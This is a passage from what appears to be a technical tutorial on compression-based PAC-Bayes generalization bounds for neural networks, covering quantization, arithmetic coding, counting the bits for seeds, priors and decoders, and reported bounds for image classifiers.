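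The straight-through estimator gets around this with a deliberate error. The program computes the loss with the rounded values but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. It then applies the update to the unrounded entry, which it keeps in memory. Suppose the levels are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and an entry is 0.03, so the network uses 0. If each step adds 0.01 to the entry, the network still uses 0 after two steps and switches to 0.1 at the third, when the entry reaches 0.06.

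Training also updates the levels. The gradient for a level is the sum of the gradients of all entries currently rounded to it, so a level shared by 200 entries moves according to their combined effect on the loss.

For MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues trained for 500 passes through the data without rounding and 30 with rounding. The best settings were d = 1,000 and k = 7, with the levels initially spaced evenly between the smallest and largest entries of w. Each trained level takes up 16 bits in the file.

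When d is very small, those 16-bit numbers can take up most of the file. Lamb and colleagues adapted a 32-layer safety classifier by training one number per layer and rounding it to 2 bits, for 64 bits in total. They used evenly spaced levels, so the codebook needed only a scale factor. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer added 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. They found that rounding to the nearest level was sufficient at this size.

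### Arithmetic coding by hand

The remaining task is to write down d indices. Arithmetic coding, described in Howard and Vitter's *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, turns the whole sequence into one interval between 0 and 1. It starts with the full interval and, for each symbol, narrows the current interval to that symbol's part, whose size is proportional to the symbol's probability.

Take three levels a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In every interval, a gets the first half, b the third quarter and c the last quarter. The message "abac" narrows the interval as follows:

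| Next symbol | Part kept | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first half | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | third quarter | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| a | first half | 1/4 to 5/16 | 1/16 |
| c | last quarter | 19/64 to 20/64 | 1/64 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the four probabilities, ½·¼·½·¼ = 1/64. In binary, 19/64 is 0.010011, and every number that begins with those six digits lies in the interval, so the file is 010011.

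The decoder reads this as 19/64, or about 0.297. That number lies in the first half of the full interval, so the first symbol is a. It lies in the third quarter of the interval from 0 to 1/2, so the second symbol is b, and two more steps give a and c. The decoder also needs the message length, here four symbols, because otherwise it would keep subdividing. For a network, it gets the length from d.

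Here the interval happens to line up with the binary digits, so log₂ 64 = 6 bits are enough. In general, a message of probability p takes at most ⌊log₂(1/p)⌋ + 2 bits, or 8 for this message. Howard and Vitter give an example with probability 1/15, where log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 and the message needs 5 bits, exactly the limit. The excess of at most 2 bits applies once to the whole file, however long it is.

Arithmetic coding can take fewer bits than the older Huffman coding. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains that Huffman coding gives each symbol its own codeword with a whole number of bits. For "abac", the Huffman codewords 0, 10 and 11 produce the same six bits as arithmetic coding. But suppose nine out of ten entries of w round to the same level, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Huffman coding still uses a full bit for the common level, although log₂(1/0.9)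 is only 0.15. Its average is 0.9·1 + 0.1·2 = 1.1 bits per symbol, while the entropy is 0.57. For 1,000 entries, Huffman coding takes about 1,100 bits and arithmetic coding about 571.

With d = 1,000, the final interval can be narrower than 2^(−2,800), too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic. Practical coders output each leading bit as soon as it is certain and then double the interval, so they never handle such small numbers.

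### Counting the bits

The coder needs probabilities, and the decoder needs the same ones. Lotfi and colleagues use the fractions p₁ to p_k of entries that ended up at each level. Under these probabilities the whole sequence has probability 2^(−d·H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of the fractions. The fractions depend on the trained network, so they have to go into the file too, as a count of ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits for each level. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.) The total length is at most

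L = ⌈d·H(p)⌉ + k·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2

H(p) can't exceed log₂ k, which it reaches when all levels are equally common. For d = 1,000 and k = 7, this gives a ceiling that holds for any trained w:

| Part of the file | Bits |
|---|---|
| Indices, at most ⌈1,000·log₂ 7⌉ | 2,808 |
| Codebook, 7 × 16 | 112 |
| Frequencies, 7 × 10 | 70 |
| Arithmetic coding excess | 2 |
| Total | 2,992 |

The codebook and the frequencies together take 182 bits, about 6% of the file. With 30 levels instead of 7, they would take 780 bits and the ceiling would rise to 5,689, so finer rounding is worthwhile only if it reduces the training error considerably.

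The frequency table is optional. An adaptive encoder and its decoder both start with a count of one for every level and update the counts after each index. For 1,000 entries spread evenly over seven levels, this would save about 48 bits. Howard and Vitter note that, in general, learning the frequencies this way takes about as many bits as sending them.

We can check the formula against the file sizes Lotfi and colleagues report, in kilobytes of 8,192 bits. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST of pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 of photographs in 100 classes.

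| Data set | d | k | Ceiling from the formula | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 7 | 0.37 KB | 0.38 KB |
| FashionMNIST | 2,500 | 7 | 0.88 KB | 0.8 KB |
| SVHN | 3,500 | 11 | 1.52 KB | 1.3 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 7 | 1.22 KB | 1.2 KB |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 11 | 4.26 KB | 4.1 KB |

Most of the reported sizes are slightly below the ceiling, as expected if some levels are more common than others. The MNIST file is 0.38 KB, or about 3,113 bits, which is 121 bits above the ceiling.

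Part of the difference comes from two items that Lotfi and colleagues add after the arithmetic coding. They add about 10 bits for the search over settings, if they tried every combination on their list, and 2·log₂ L, about 23 bits, to mark the end of the file. That leaves roughly 90 bits unexplained, or about 50 if 0.38 is a rounded-up 0.375. Storing the seven levels at 32 bits would explain the remainder, and so would a kilobyte of 8,000 bits, but the paper specifies 16-bit levels and its supplement specifies 8,192 bits. The discrepancy has little effect on the guarantee, because at n = 60,000, 121 bits change Hoeffding's gap by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

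### Decoding and checking

The decoder reads the codebook and the counts, reconstructs the d indices and replaces each index with its level to get the rounded list ŵ. It then generates θ₀ and P from the seed and computes θ₀ + Pŵ. The resulting network is the hypothesis h in the bound, so the empirical risk has to be its training error, which is usually a little higher than the error before rounding.

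Running the decoder is worthwhile because a length formula can't reveal that something is missing from the file. In the instructions for their code, Lotfi and colleagues tell users to set the seed explicitly, since a later run can't otherwise rebuild the projection. A new version of the random number generator would cause the same failure. Batch normalization layers are a less obvious problem because they keep running averages of their inputs. These averages come from the training data and are not part of w, so a decoder that has only ŵ can't reproduce them. Either the file has to contain them or the network has to work without them.

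Floating-point rounding can also change the weights slightly, because different graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. The safest check is to decode on a fixed software setup, compare all N weights exactly, and compute the training error from the decoded weights.

### When another code is better

Pruning deletes most of the weights and stores the rest. Li and colleagues point out that this also confines the network to a subspace, one aligned with the axes of the weight space and chosen using the data. In experiments by Araya and colleagues, pruned networks that were trained further often needed fewer nonzero weights than random subspaces needed dimensions.

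Storing fewer numbers does not necessarily take fewer bits, though, because the file also has to record which weights survived pruning. If 1.2% survive, recording their positions takes about 0.094 bits for every weight in the original network, or about 37,500 bits for a network of 400,000 weights. The values of the surviving weights take additional bits. A random subspace doesn't need this record, since the seed generates its directions. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning and left the rest of their method unchanged, the MNIST file grew from 0.4 to 6.5 KB and the CIFAR-10 file from 1.2 to 57.8 KB.

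For a bound on tens of thousands of examples, the random subspace is a better choice than pruning. Pruning makes sense if the network also has to run quickly, because a decoded subspace network has all N weights and runs no faster than an uncompressed one.

LoRA fine-tunes large models by freezing each pretrained weight matrix it adapts and adding the product of two thin matrices, called low-rank factors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and factors of width 4, it trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Encoding these numbers still takes tens of thousands of bits for one matrix, so LoRA alone needs a larger sample than a random subspace does. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how later work combined the two in SubLoRA, which trains the low-rank factors inside a random subspace.

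With more data, the accuracy lost by restricting training so severely outweighs the benefit of a shorter file. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compared LoRA with two other ways of building large weight matrices from fewer numbers, Kronecker products and Monarch matrices. The method that gave the lowest loss depended on the number of trainable parameters.

Plain quantization stores every weight in a few bits and does not change training. The file size grows in proportion to N, so the sample must be much larger than the network. At two bits per weight, Hoeffding's bound limits the gap to a tenth of the range of the loss only if there are about 69 data points per weight. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues applied this method to LLaMA2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and counted each of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as a data point. That is 17 data points per weight, which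 limits the gap to about a fifth of the range at two bits per weight.

*Requential Coding* (2026) varies model size from 1.7 million to 247 million weights while keeping the training data fixed at 2 billion tokens, which reduces the number of tokens per weight from over 1,000 to about 8. The bounds from plain quantization diverge as the models grow.

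## Which choices must be paid for in bits

The architecture, starting weights, projection and decompression program are all part of the decoder and add nothing to L(h), so a reported bound can look tight just because information was moved from the file into the decoder. An auditor therefore has to list everything the decoder uses and find out when each item was chosen.

### Anything fixed before the sample is free

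The decoder determines which network each file stands for, and therefore each network's share of the failure probability δ. If the decoder is fixed before anyone sees the sample, the bound holds without extra bits for the choice of decoder. An architecture with a billion weights, a long decompression program, and a single seed each add 0 bits if they are chosen beforehand.

### A later choice among K options costs log₂ K bits

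If the decoder needs a setting that somebody chose after looking at the sample, the file has to include it. Specifying one of K options on a list fixed in advance takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. Lamb and colleagues note that dividing δ by K instead adds log₂ K bits to the complexity term without the rounding.

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) searched over 4 learning rates for the rounding stage, 18 subspace dimensions, 5 choices for the number of levels and 2 ways of placing the initial levels. That makes 4 × 18 × 5 × 2 = 720 combinations, so specifying the chosen one takes 10 bits.

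Fewer bits would have been enough, because the decoder needs the subspace dimension d and the number of levels k but not the learning rate or the initial placement of the levels. Those two settings only influenced which w the training found, and the bound already holds for every w. Specifying one of the remaining 90 combinations of d and k takes 7 bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* again includes bits for the learning rate, which is harmless but unnecessary. It also includes bits for the weight used to mix the model's output with a uniform distribution, which are necessary because the mixing changes the predictions.

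The list has to be complete. Someone who keeps adding subspace dimensions after seeing results can instead allow every dimension d up to the number of weights N. Encoding d then takes 16 bits for a network of 44,426 weights.

Ten extra bits matter more when the file is short and the sample is small. They raise Hoeffding's bound on the generalization gap by 0.02 percentage points for a 3,000-bit file and 60,000 examples, but by 1.1 points for an 80-bit file and 792 examples.

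### Only one seed is free

Picking the best of 1,024 seeds adds 10 bits to the description length. A two-class problem whose labels are coin flips shows what happens if those bits are left out. Every network has a population risk of 50% on this problem. If the subspace dimension is zero, the file is empty and the seed alone determines the network.

Suppose someone tries 1,024 seeds on 1,000 examples and picks the network with the lowest error. If the networks' guesses are unrelated, that network will typically be wrong on about 45% of the sample, though its true error is 50%. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points if the bound ignores the choice of seed, which gives a false upper bound of 48.7%. Counting the 10 bits needed to specify the seed raises the margin to 7.0 points and the bound to 51.9%, which is above the true error.

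Each doubling of the number of seeds tried hides one more bit that the file length doesn't include. A search can't hide much this way, since even a billion training runs add only 30 bits. But a seed doesn't have to come from a search, so if its bits aren't counted, it can hide any amount of information. If the generator accepts numbers of any length, someone could use all 3,000 bits of the file as the seed, have the generator read them back, and report a file of length zero.

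Lamb and colleagues write the seed into the file with a code that gives small numbers short codewords. Seed 42 adds 10 bits to the file and seed 1,000,000 adds 28, so an auditor doesn't need to ask how many seeds anyone tried.

A search can lower the bound even after counting the bits needed to specify the choice. When Lotfi and colleagues (2022) repeated their bound computation ten times, the bounds for networks trained from scratch varied by about half a percentage point in either direction. Reporting the best of ten runs with different seeds would add 4 bits to the description, which would raise the bound by about 0.01 percentage points for a 3,000-bit file.

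### The file has to mark its own end

There are 2^L files of length L. If each gets the weight 2^(−L), the files of a single length have a total weight of 1, which is the most the proof allows. Allowing every length from 1 to 5,000 raises the total to 5,000, and the proof then bounds the failure probability by 5,000·δ, which is vacuous unless δ is below 1/5,000. The solution is to put the length at the front of the file, encoded so that the decoder can detect where the length ends.

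The Elias gamma code uses zeros to mark how long a number is. In binary, 3,000 is 101110111000, which has 12 digits. The code puts 11 zeros in front, for a total of 23 bits. The decoder counts the zeros before the first 1 to work out how many digits to read. The Elias delta code instead writes the number of digits, 12, in gamma code, which takes 7 bits. It then writes the other 11 digits of 3,000, leaving out the first because it is always 1, for a total of 18 bits.

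| How the file marks its end | Cost for a 3,000-bit file |
|---|---|
| Flat allowance used by Zhou and colleagues | 72 bits |
| Elias gamma code | 23 bits |
| Elias delta code | 18 bits |
| Fixed-width length field, files up to 5,000 bits | 13 bits |

The last option uses the fewest bits here, but it requires fixing the maximum length in advance. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) use 2·log₂ L bits, which is close to the gamma code. This is slightly too few, by less than one bit, because the corresponding weights 1/L² add up to about 1.64 instead of 1.

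For short files these small items add up. Here is the full bill for the smallest safety classifier update that Lamb and colleagues describe, assuming that the seed was 42:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| 32 trained numbers, 2 bits each | 64 |
| One shared scale factor | 16 |
| Seed | 10 |
| Flag for whether the file is compressed | 1 |
| Choice among up to 22 configurations | 5 |
| End marker, Elias delta | 11 |
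| Total | 107 |

On their smallest data set, with 792 examples, going from 80 to 107 bits raises Hoeffding's gap from 19.2 to 22.1 points.

### The programming language is part of the decoder

Kolmogorov complexity can differ between two programming languages by up to a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one into the other. That constant is large at the file sizes relevant here. A 10 KB translator has 81,920 bits, and a file of that length would have a Hoeffding gap of 69 percentage points at n = 60,000.

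The decoder adds no bits to the description length if it is fixed in advance, because the theorem holds for any language chosen that way. The theorem doesn't identify one language as correct, so two researchers with different decoders can report very different bounds for the same network, and both bounds can be valid. If they design or switch the decoder after seeing the trained network, they must count the bits needed to specify that change.

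The choice of compressor can add slightly to the description length. Lamb and colleagues compared three standard compressors on their trained updates, and Brotli gave the shortest output every time. In one case it took 4,480 bits where gzip took 5,032. Their one-bit flag covers only the choice between Brotli and no compression. If they chose Brotli because of this comparison, the flag should distinguish four options (the three compressors and no compression) and take 2 bits. The extra bit is small compared with the 552 bits Brotli saved over gzip in that case.

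### An architecture can carry information about a benchmark

Lotfi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset from 2009. The network uses batch normalization, a later technique that rescales the signals inside a network. They may well have fixed this architecture before running any experiments, but other people had already spent years finding out what works on CIFAR-10.

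Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, measure this kind of leak for test sets. They imagine a referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing learned since. A model's complexity is the length of the shortest description from which this referee could reproduce the result. The referee would understand "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than the ImageNet test set. "Use Batch Normalization" would need an explanation, because the technique is newer and may have become popular by doing well on such benchmarks.

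"Rip van Winkle's Razor" estimates the description length of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, at 426 to 1,032 bits, counting English at 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. The low figure assumes that the referee, the reader of the description, already knows AlexNet, an influential network from 2012 that may predate the test set. ResNet-152 has an error of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images, where an error means that none of its five guesses is right. The resulting bounds on its population error range from 7.39% to 9.49%.

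This description includes the training method, which a decoder of finished weights doesn't need, so 1,032 bits is probably more than an architecture alone requires. Even adding all 1,032 bits to the 1.2 KB CIFAR-10 file would raise Hoeffding's gap only from 26.1 to 27.4 points. The bounds in papers that leave out the architecture are therefore somewhat optimistic, but the omission doesn't explain their results.

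The same number of bits per word applies to prompts. Lamb and colleagues point out that a prompt fixed in advance belongs to the decoder, while one chosen using the sample must be included in the file. At 10 bits per word, a 50-word prompt takes 500 bits, which on 792 examples allows a gap of 47 points. Choosing among 32 prompts written beforehand needs only 5 bits.

### A pretrained network is free only if it is independent of the sample

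Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network. If the decoder contains that network, the file only has to describe the changes, and L(h) becomes a conditional code length, the number of bits needed for h given the pretrained network. Transfer-learning bounds for image classifiers and bounds for safety classifiers both work this way. The largest of those safety classifiers have 8 billion weights, or about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, but the bound counts only the bits in the file, which number about a hundred.

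The bound's validity therefore depends mostly on whether the part left out of the bit count is independent of the sample. If the pretrained network had memorized the labels of all 792 examples, then with a 107-bit file and zero training error, the kl form of the bound would still give an error of at most 9.3%, however badly the classifier did on new prompts.

Lamb and colleagues state the condition clearly, but their evidence that it holds is that they are "not aware" of the benchmarks being in the training data of the networks they start from. That is weak evidence for models whose developers collected text from the web. For two of the four benchmarks, the sample is the public training split, the part that developers of safety classifiers are most likely to train on.

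The best way to make sure that the examples didn't influence the weights is to check that people wrote them after the developer published the weights or a checksum of them. The examples themselves have to be new, because a data set compiled last month from old web pages could overlap with the training data. Searching the training corpus for the examples is a weaker check, because few outsiders have access to the corpus and a search finds copies more easily than paraphrases or translations. Testing whether the model can recite the examples is weaker still, because it can prove overlap but can't rule it out.

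A pretrained network can also depend on a benchmark it was never trained on. If its developers compared 1,000 versions on the benchmark and released the best, that choice carries up to 10 bits of information about it. An auditor who knows the number of versions can add those bits to the file's length. If the network was trained on the benchmark, no similar correction is possible, because nobody can say how many bits about it training put into the weights.

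### A prior trained on part of the sample is valid on the rest

Researchers who have no independent pretrained network can split the sample, as described earlier, and put a network trained on the first part in the decoder. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives this rule in PAC-Bayes form, which for a single network h becomes

kl( R̂₂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ (ln 1/P₁(h) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂

where P₁ is the prior built from the first part, R̂₂ is the empirical risk on the second part, and n₂ is the number of examples in the second part (at least 8). The final training of h may use both parts.

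With 50,000 examples and a gap of 10 percentage points, the Hoeffding bound allows a file of 1,438 bits. If 80% of the examples are used to choose the prior, the remaining 10,000 allow only 284 bits. Trying three splits and reporting the best adds another 2 bits to the description length.

The prior can also depend on the whole sample. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy prove that this is valid if the method for choosing the prior is differentially private, which means that replacing any one example hardly changes the probabilities of the method's possible outputs. The bound then needs an extra term that accounts for how much the prior may have adapted to the sample. Catoni's approach instead gives more prior weight to predictors with low empirical risk and corrects the bound for this. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* reports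 no known application of this approach to neural networks.

### The dispute over data-dependent priors

Bounds with a prior trained on part of the sample can be very tight. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained these:

| Data set | Share of the sample used for the prior | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 80% | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 50% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 16.6% |
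| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 40.9% |

They then argued that these numbers do nothing to explain why the networks generalize. In every row, the best subspace dimension was zero, so the final network is exactly the one that ordinary training produced from the first part of the data. The second part was used only to measure its error. The complexity term is reduced to a few bits for the settings, and the rest of the bound is Hoeffding's inequality applied to a held-out test. The learning took place while the prior was being made, and the bound does not limit how many bits that learning put into the weights.

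Lotfi and colleagues extend the criticism to other people's bounds. The best previous result of this type on CIFAR-10, 16.7%, came from a more elaborate method. They argue that if such a method can't clearly beat a plain held-out test of its own prior, its bound shows only that the prior was already good.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) makes the main case for data-dependent priors. It shows that even the best prior that ignores the sample can give a vacuous bound for a learner that generalizes well. The learner in its example is a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 data points. Each data point contains the same useful signal plus fresh noise in many other dimensions. The learner adds the first data point to its weights at full strength, the second at half strength, the third at one-third strength, and so on.

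The noise from the early examples stays in the weights. It does little harm to the predictions, but it differs from sample to sample, so a prior fixed in advance can't include it, and describing it takes many bits. About 98% of the variance of this noise comes from the first 24 examples. A prior that depends on those examples already contains most of the noise, and the expected bound on the remaining 76 drops to about 15%.

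The example proves that a long description can consist mostly of accidental details of training that have little to do with the error on new data. A vacuous bound with a fixed prior is therefore no evidence that a network generalizes badly. The example is less convincing as a reply to Lotfi and colleagues, whose paper came later. After a single training example, the classifier's weights already contain the useful signal, so testing it on held-out data after 24 examples would probably have given a good bound too.

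Dziugaite and colleagues partly agree with the other group. They call a held-out bound "useless for understanding", because it certifies that a classifier generalizes but doesn't explain why. They hope that a data-dependent prior can explain more by measuring how well early training predicts the final weights. On MNIST they found that it predicts them fairly well, and their bound was 11%, compared with 46% earlier.

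But when they trained networks to minimize the bound directly, the error kept falling as the share of data used for the prior rose to about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the best network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. This supports Lotfi and colleagues, since most of the learning had again moved into the prior, which the bound doesn't count.

All of these bounds are valid guarantees. But to claim that a short description explains why a network generalizes, researchers must count the bits for everything that training learned from the data. An auditor can test the weaker claim that the bound adds something to its prior by computing a held-out bound for the prior alone and comparing the two bounds.

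## Results for image classifiers

The first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks were for image classifiers. The figures below are upper limits on the error rate. Unless noted otherwise, the prior was fixed before the sample was drawn, so the bit count includes everything the network learned from the images. Random guessing gives an error of 90% with ten equally common classes and 99.9% on ImageNet.

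### From two classes to ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) published the first such bound in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Their network sorted MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. They started from weights found by ordinary training, then adjusted a Gaussian distribution around them to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. The distribution can be wide where small weight changes do little harm, which saves bits. The resulting bound on the error rate was 16.1%. It applies to a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction, and obtaining it required a special training procedure.

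Zhou and colleagues instead used the file size of a network compressed with standard tools. They trained LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on all ten digits, deleted all but 1.5% of the weights and stored each remaining weight in 4 bits. The file was 8.1 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). The weights' values take up about 3.2 KiB, and most of the rest records their positions. A correction for the network's tolerance of small weight changes reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB, which gave a bound of 46%.

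The same method produced the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues took MobileNet, a network designed for phones, deleted two-thirds of its weights and compressed the rest to 452 KiB, or 350 KiB after the correction. The network classified 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. Hoeffding's formula would have given a vacuous 123%, so the result depended on Catoni's bound.

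Zhou and colleagues' count leaves out the biases and batch-normalization parameters, which they considered negligible. This version of MobileNet has about 5,500 normalized channels. At four 32-bit numbers per channel, these parameters would add about 86 KiB and raise the bound to about 98%. That is still better than guessing, but the margin would shrink by almost half.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) returned to Gaussian distributions over weights in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* and reached 21.7% on MNIST. When Lotfi and colleagues ran that method on CIFAR-10, they got 89.9%, which is barely better than guessing. Their own method, the random subspace with arithmetic-coded levels, gave 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. (The text of their paper gives 94.1% for ImageNet, while its tables give 93.5%.)

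### What the reported bounds consist of

The MNIST file has about 3,113 bits. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula allows a gap of

√( (3,113·0.693 + 3.0) / 120,000 ) = 0.134

or 13.4 points. That is already more than the reported total of 11.6%, which also includes the training error. The difference comes from Catoni's bound, which Lotfi and colleagues used. In the equivalent kl form, the right-hand side is 0.036, and a bound of 11.6% corresponds to a training error of about 4%. For the same network, Hoeffding's bound would be about 17%.

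Their paper prints Catoni's bound without the minus signs in the exponents, but the reported numbers can't have come from that version.

The same calculation gives an approximate training error for each of their networks:

| Data set | File size | Reported bound | Implied training error | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 4% | 17% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 16% | 35% |
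| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 16% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 32% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 63% | 111% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 73% | 105% |

The ImageNet network misclassified nearly three-quarters of its training images. The MobileNet of Zhou and colleagues was far more accurate, but its bound was looser because its file was almost eight times as long.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, criticize the compression bounds because they found that as the sample grew, the training error of the compressed network rose toward its test error, while the complexity term stayed almost constant. In their view, such a bound measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains why the original network generalizes.

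The table supports the first part of this criticism for CIFAR-10, where training error makes up more than half of the bound even though ordinary training can fit the same images perfectly. The constant complexity term is weaker evidence, because if the subspace dimension d and the number of levels k are fixed, the file length is close to d·log₂ k whatever the sample size. Someone minimizing the bound would choose a larger d for a larger sample.

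### Changing one thing at a time

Lotfi and colleagues also changed one part of the setup at a time and compared the resulting bounds. These comparisons can be informative even when the bounds are loose.

Replacing the random subspace with pruning, which made the files longer, also loosened the bounds:

| Data set | Bound, subspace | Bound, pruning | File, subspace | File, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
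| MNIST | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.4 KB | 6.5 KB |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 54.9% | 0.8 KB | 3.5 KB |
| SVHN | 36.1% | 74.4% | 1.3 KB | 4.3 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 100.0% | 1.2 KB | 57.8 KB |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 99.9% | 4.1 KB | 50.7 KB |

With pruning, the MNIST bound is close to the 46% that Zhou and colleagues obtained four years earlier. Nearly all of the improvement on MNIST therefore came from the subspace rather than from better quantization or coding. On the two CIFAR data sets, Lotfi and colleagues stopped after pruning 52.1% of the weights because accuracy fell sharply beyond that point.

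A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, while a fully connected network treats the pixels as an unordered list. Lotfi and colleagues compared one of each on CIFAR-10, both with about 500,000 weights. The convolutional network had a shorter description for a given accuracy and a better generalization bound.

They then scrambled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that filters detect. The convolutional network became much less compressible, and its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network, which had never used those patterns. Li and colleagues similarly found that shuffling the pixels of MNIST raised a convolutional network's intrinsic dimension almost fivefold. The length of the code therefore depends on how well the architecture matches the data.

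An equivariant network has a built-in symmetry. Lotfi and colleagues tested one whose internal features changed predictably when the input was rotated by a multiple of 45 degrees. They compared this network, which had 1.451 million weights, to an ordinary one with 1.447 million. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, the equivariant network was more compressible and had the better bound. This advantage disappeared on the 60,000 ordinary, upright digits.

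**Random batches.** Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and many researchers have suggested that this randomness is what steers training toward networks that generalize. Lotfi and colleagues also trained with the full data set at every step:

| Data set and network | Bound, stochastic | Best bound, full batch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6% | 11.2% |
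| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4% |

They conclude that the randomness may help but isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalize. The bounds support the claim that full-batch training can also find compressible networks. But in the last row, which they don't discuss in the main text, full-batch training is 3.2 points worse, several times the half-point variation between repeated runs. Randomness may therefore still matter for the network with their best CIFAR-10 bound.

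**Pretraining.** Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The file shrank only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0 KB, but the implied training error fell from about 32% to about 14%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lower training error. About a kilobyte of changes could achieve more because the starting weights already contained useful image features.

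Pretraining also helped on the other data sets:

| Data set | Pretrained on | Bound from scratch | Bound with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 81.3% |

As with any pretrained network in the decoder, these bounds count only the bits for fine-tuning.

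### Why a network that fits random labels needs a long file

Lotfi and colleagues got no useful generalization bound for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Networks trained in a small subspace couldn't fit the labels, and those trained in a large one took more bits to encode than the labels did. Lotfi and colleagues also prove that no better code could have given a useful bound.

The decoder and the n training images are fixed, and each label is drawn at random from C classes, so that all Cⁿ labellings are equally likely. Each file decodes to one network, which gives each image one label. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) files of at most m bits, so the chance that any of them reproduces all n labels is less than 2^(m+1)/Cⁿ. If m = n·log₂ C − c, this chance is below 2^(1−c).

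For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, n·log₂ C is about 166,096 bits. With c = 21, the chance that any file of at most 166,075 bits reproduces all the labels is less than one in a million. This bound covers every possible file, so it applies to any compression method fixed in advance.

A network that gets some of the random labels wrong can have a shorter file. But adding a list of corrections to its file gives a complete description of the labels, so the two together still need about n·log₂ C bits. If the network gets a fraction q of the labels wrong, the corrections take about n·H(q) bits to say which labels are wrong and n·q·log₂(C − 1) bits to give the right ones. Up to a few dozen bits, therefore,

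L(h) ≥ n·( log₂ C − H(q) − q·log₂(C − 1) )

With ten classes and a training error of 10%, the minimum is about 126,800 bits. Lotfi and colleagues use the network's logarithmic loss instead of a list of corrections.

Multiplying the right-hand side by ln 2 and dividing by n gives exactly kl(q‖1 − 1/C). The kl form of the bound therefore can't fall noticeably below 1 − 1/C, the error rate of guessing, whatever the network's file length and training error.

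### A limit for real labels

Zhou and colleagues proved a related limit that doesn't require random labels. In their argument, a coin toss for each of n pairs of examples decides which example goes into the training set. If the trained network makes fewer errors on training examples than on new ones, its errors help someone who has the network and all the pairs guess how the coins fell. The network must therefore contain information about the coin tosses, and a very short file can't hold much of that information.

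Let q be the average training error, p the average error on new data and a = (q + p)/2. For a training procedure whose result depends only on the sample, the average file length is at least

n·[ 1 − a·H( q/(q + p) ) − (1 − a)·H( (1 − q)/(2 − q − p) ) ] bits

When trained on 50,000 true labels, the Inception network in the random-label experiment had zero training error and a test error of 14.25%. If these errors are typical, the formula gives a minimum of about 3,800 bits. With random labels and an error of 90% on new data, it gives a minimum of about 37,900 bits, much less than the 166,075 bits from direct counting.

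The kl bound gives a stronger result when it is solved for file size instead of error. If a network has zero training error and a true error of 14.25%, the bound with δ = 0.05 would be false for any file shorter than about 11,100 bits. The bound fails for at most 5% of training sets, so for at least 95% of them, a code fixed beforehand cannot describe such a network in fewer bits. Every compression bound similarly limits how far an overfitted network can be compressed.

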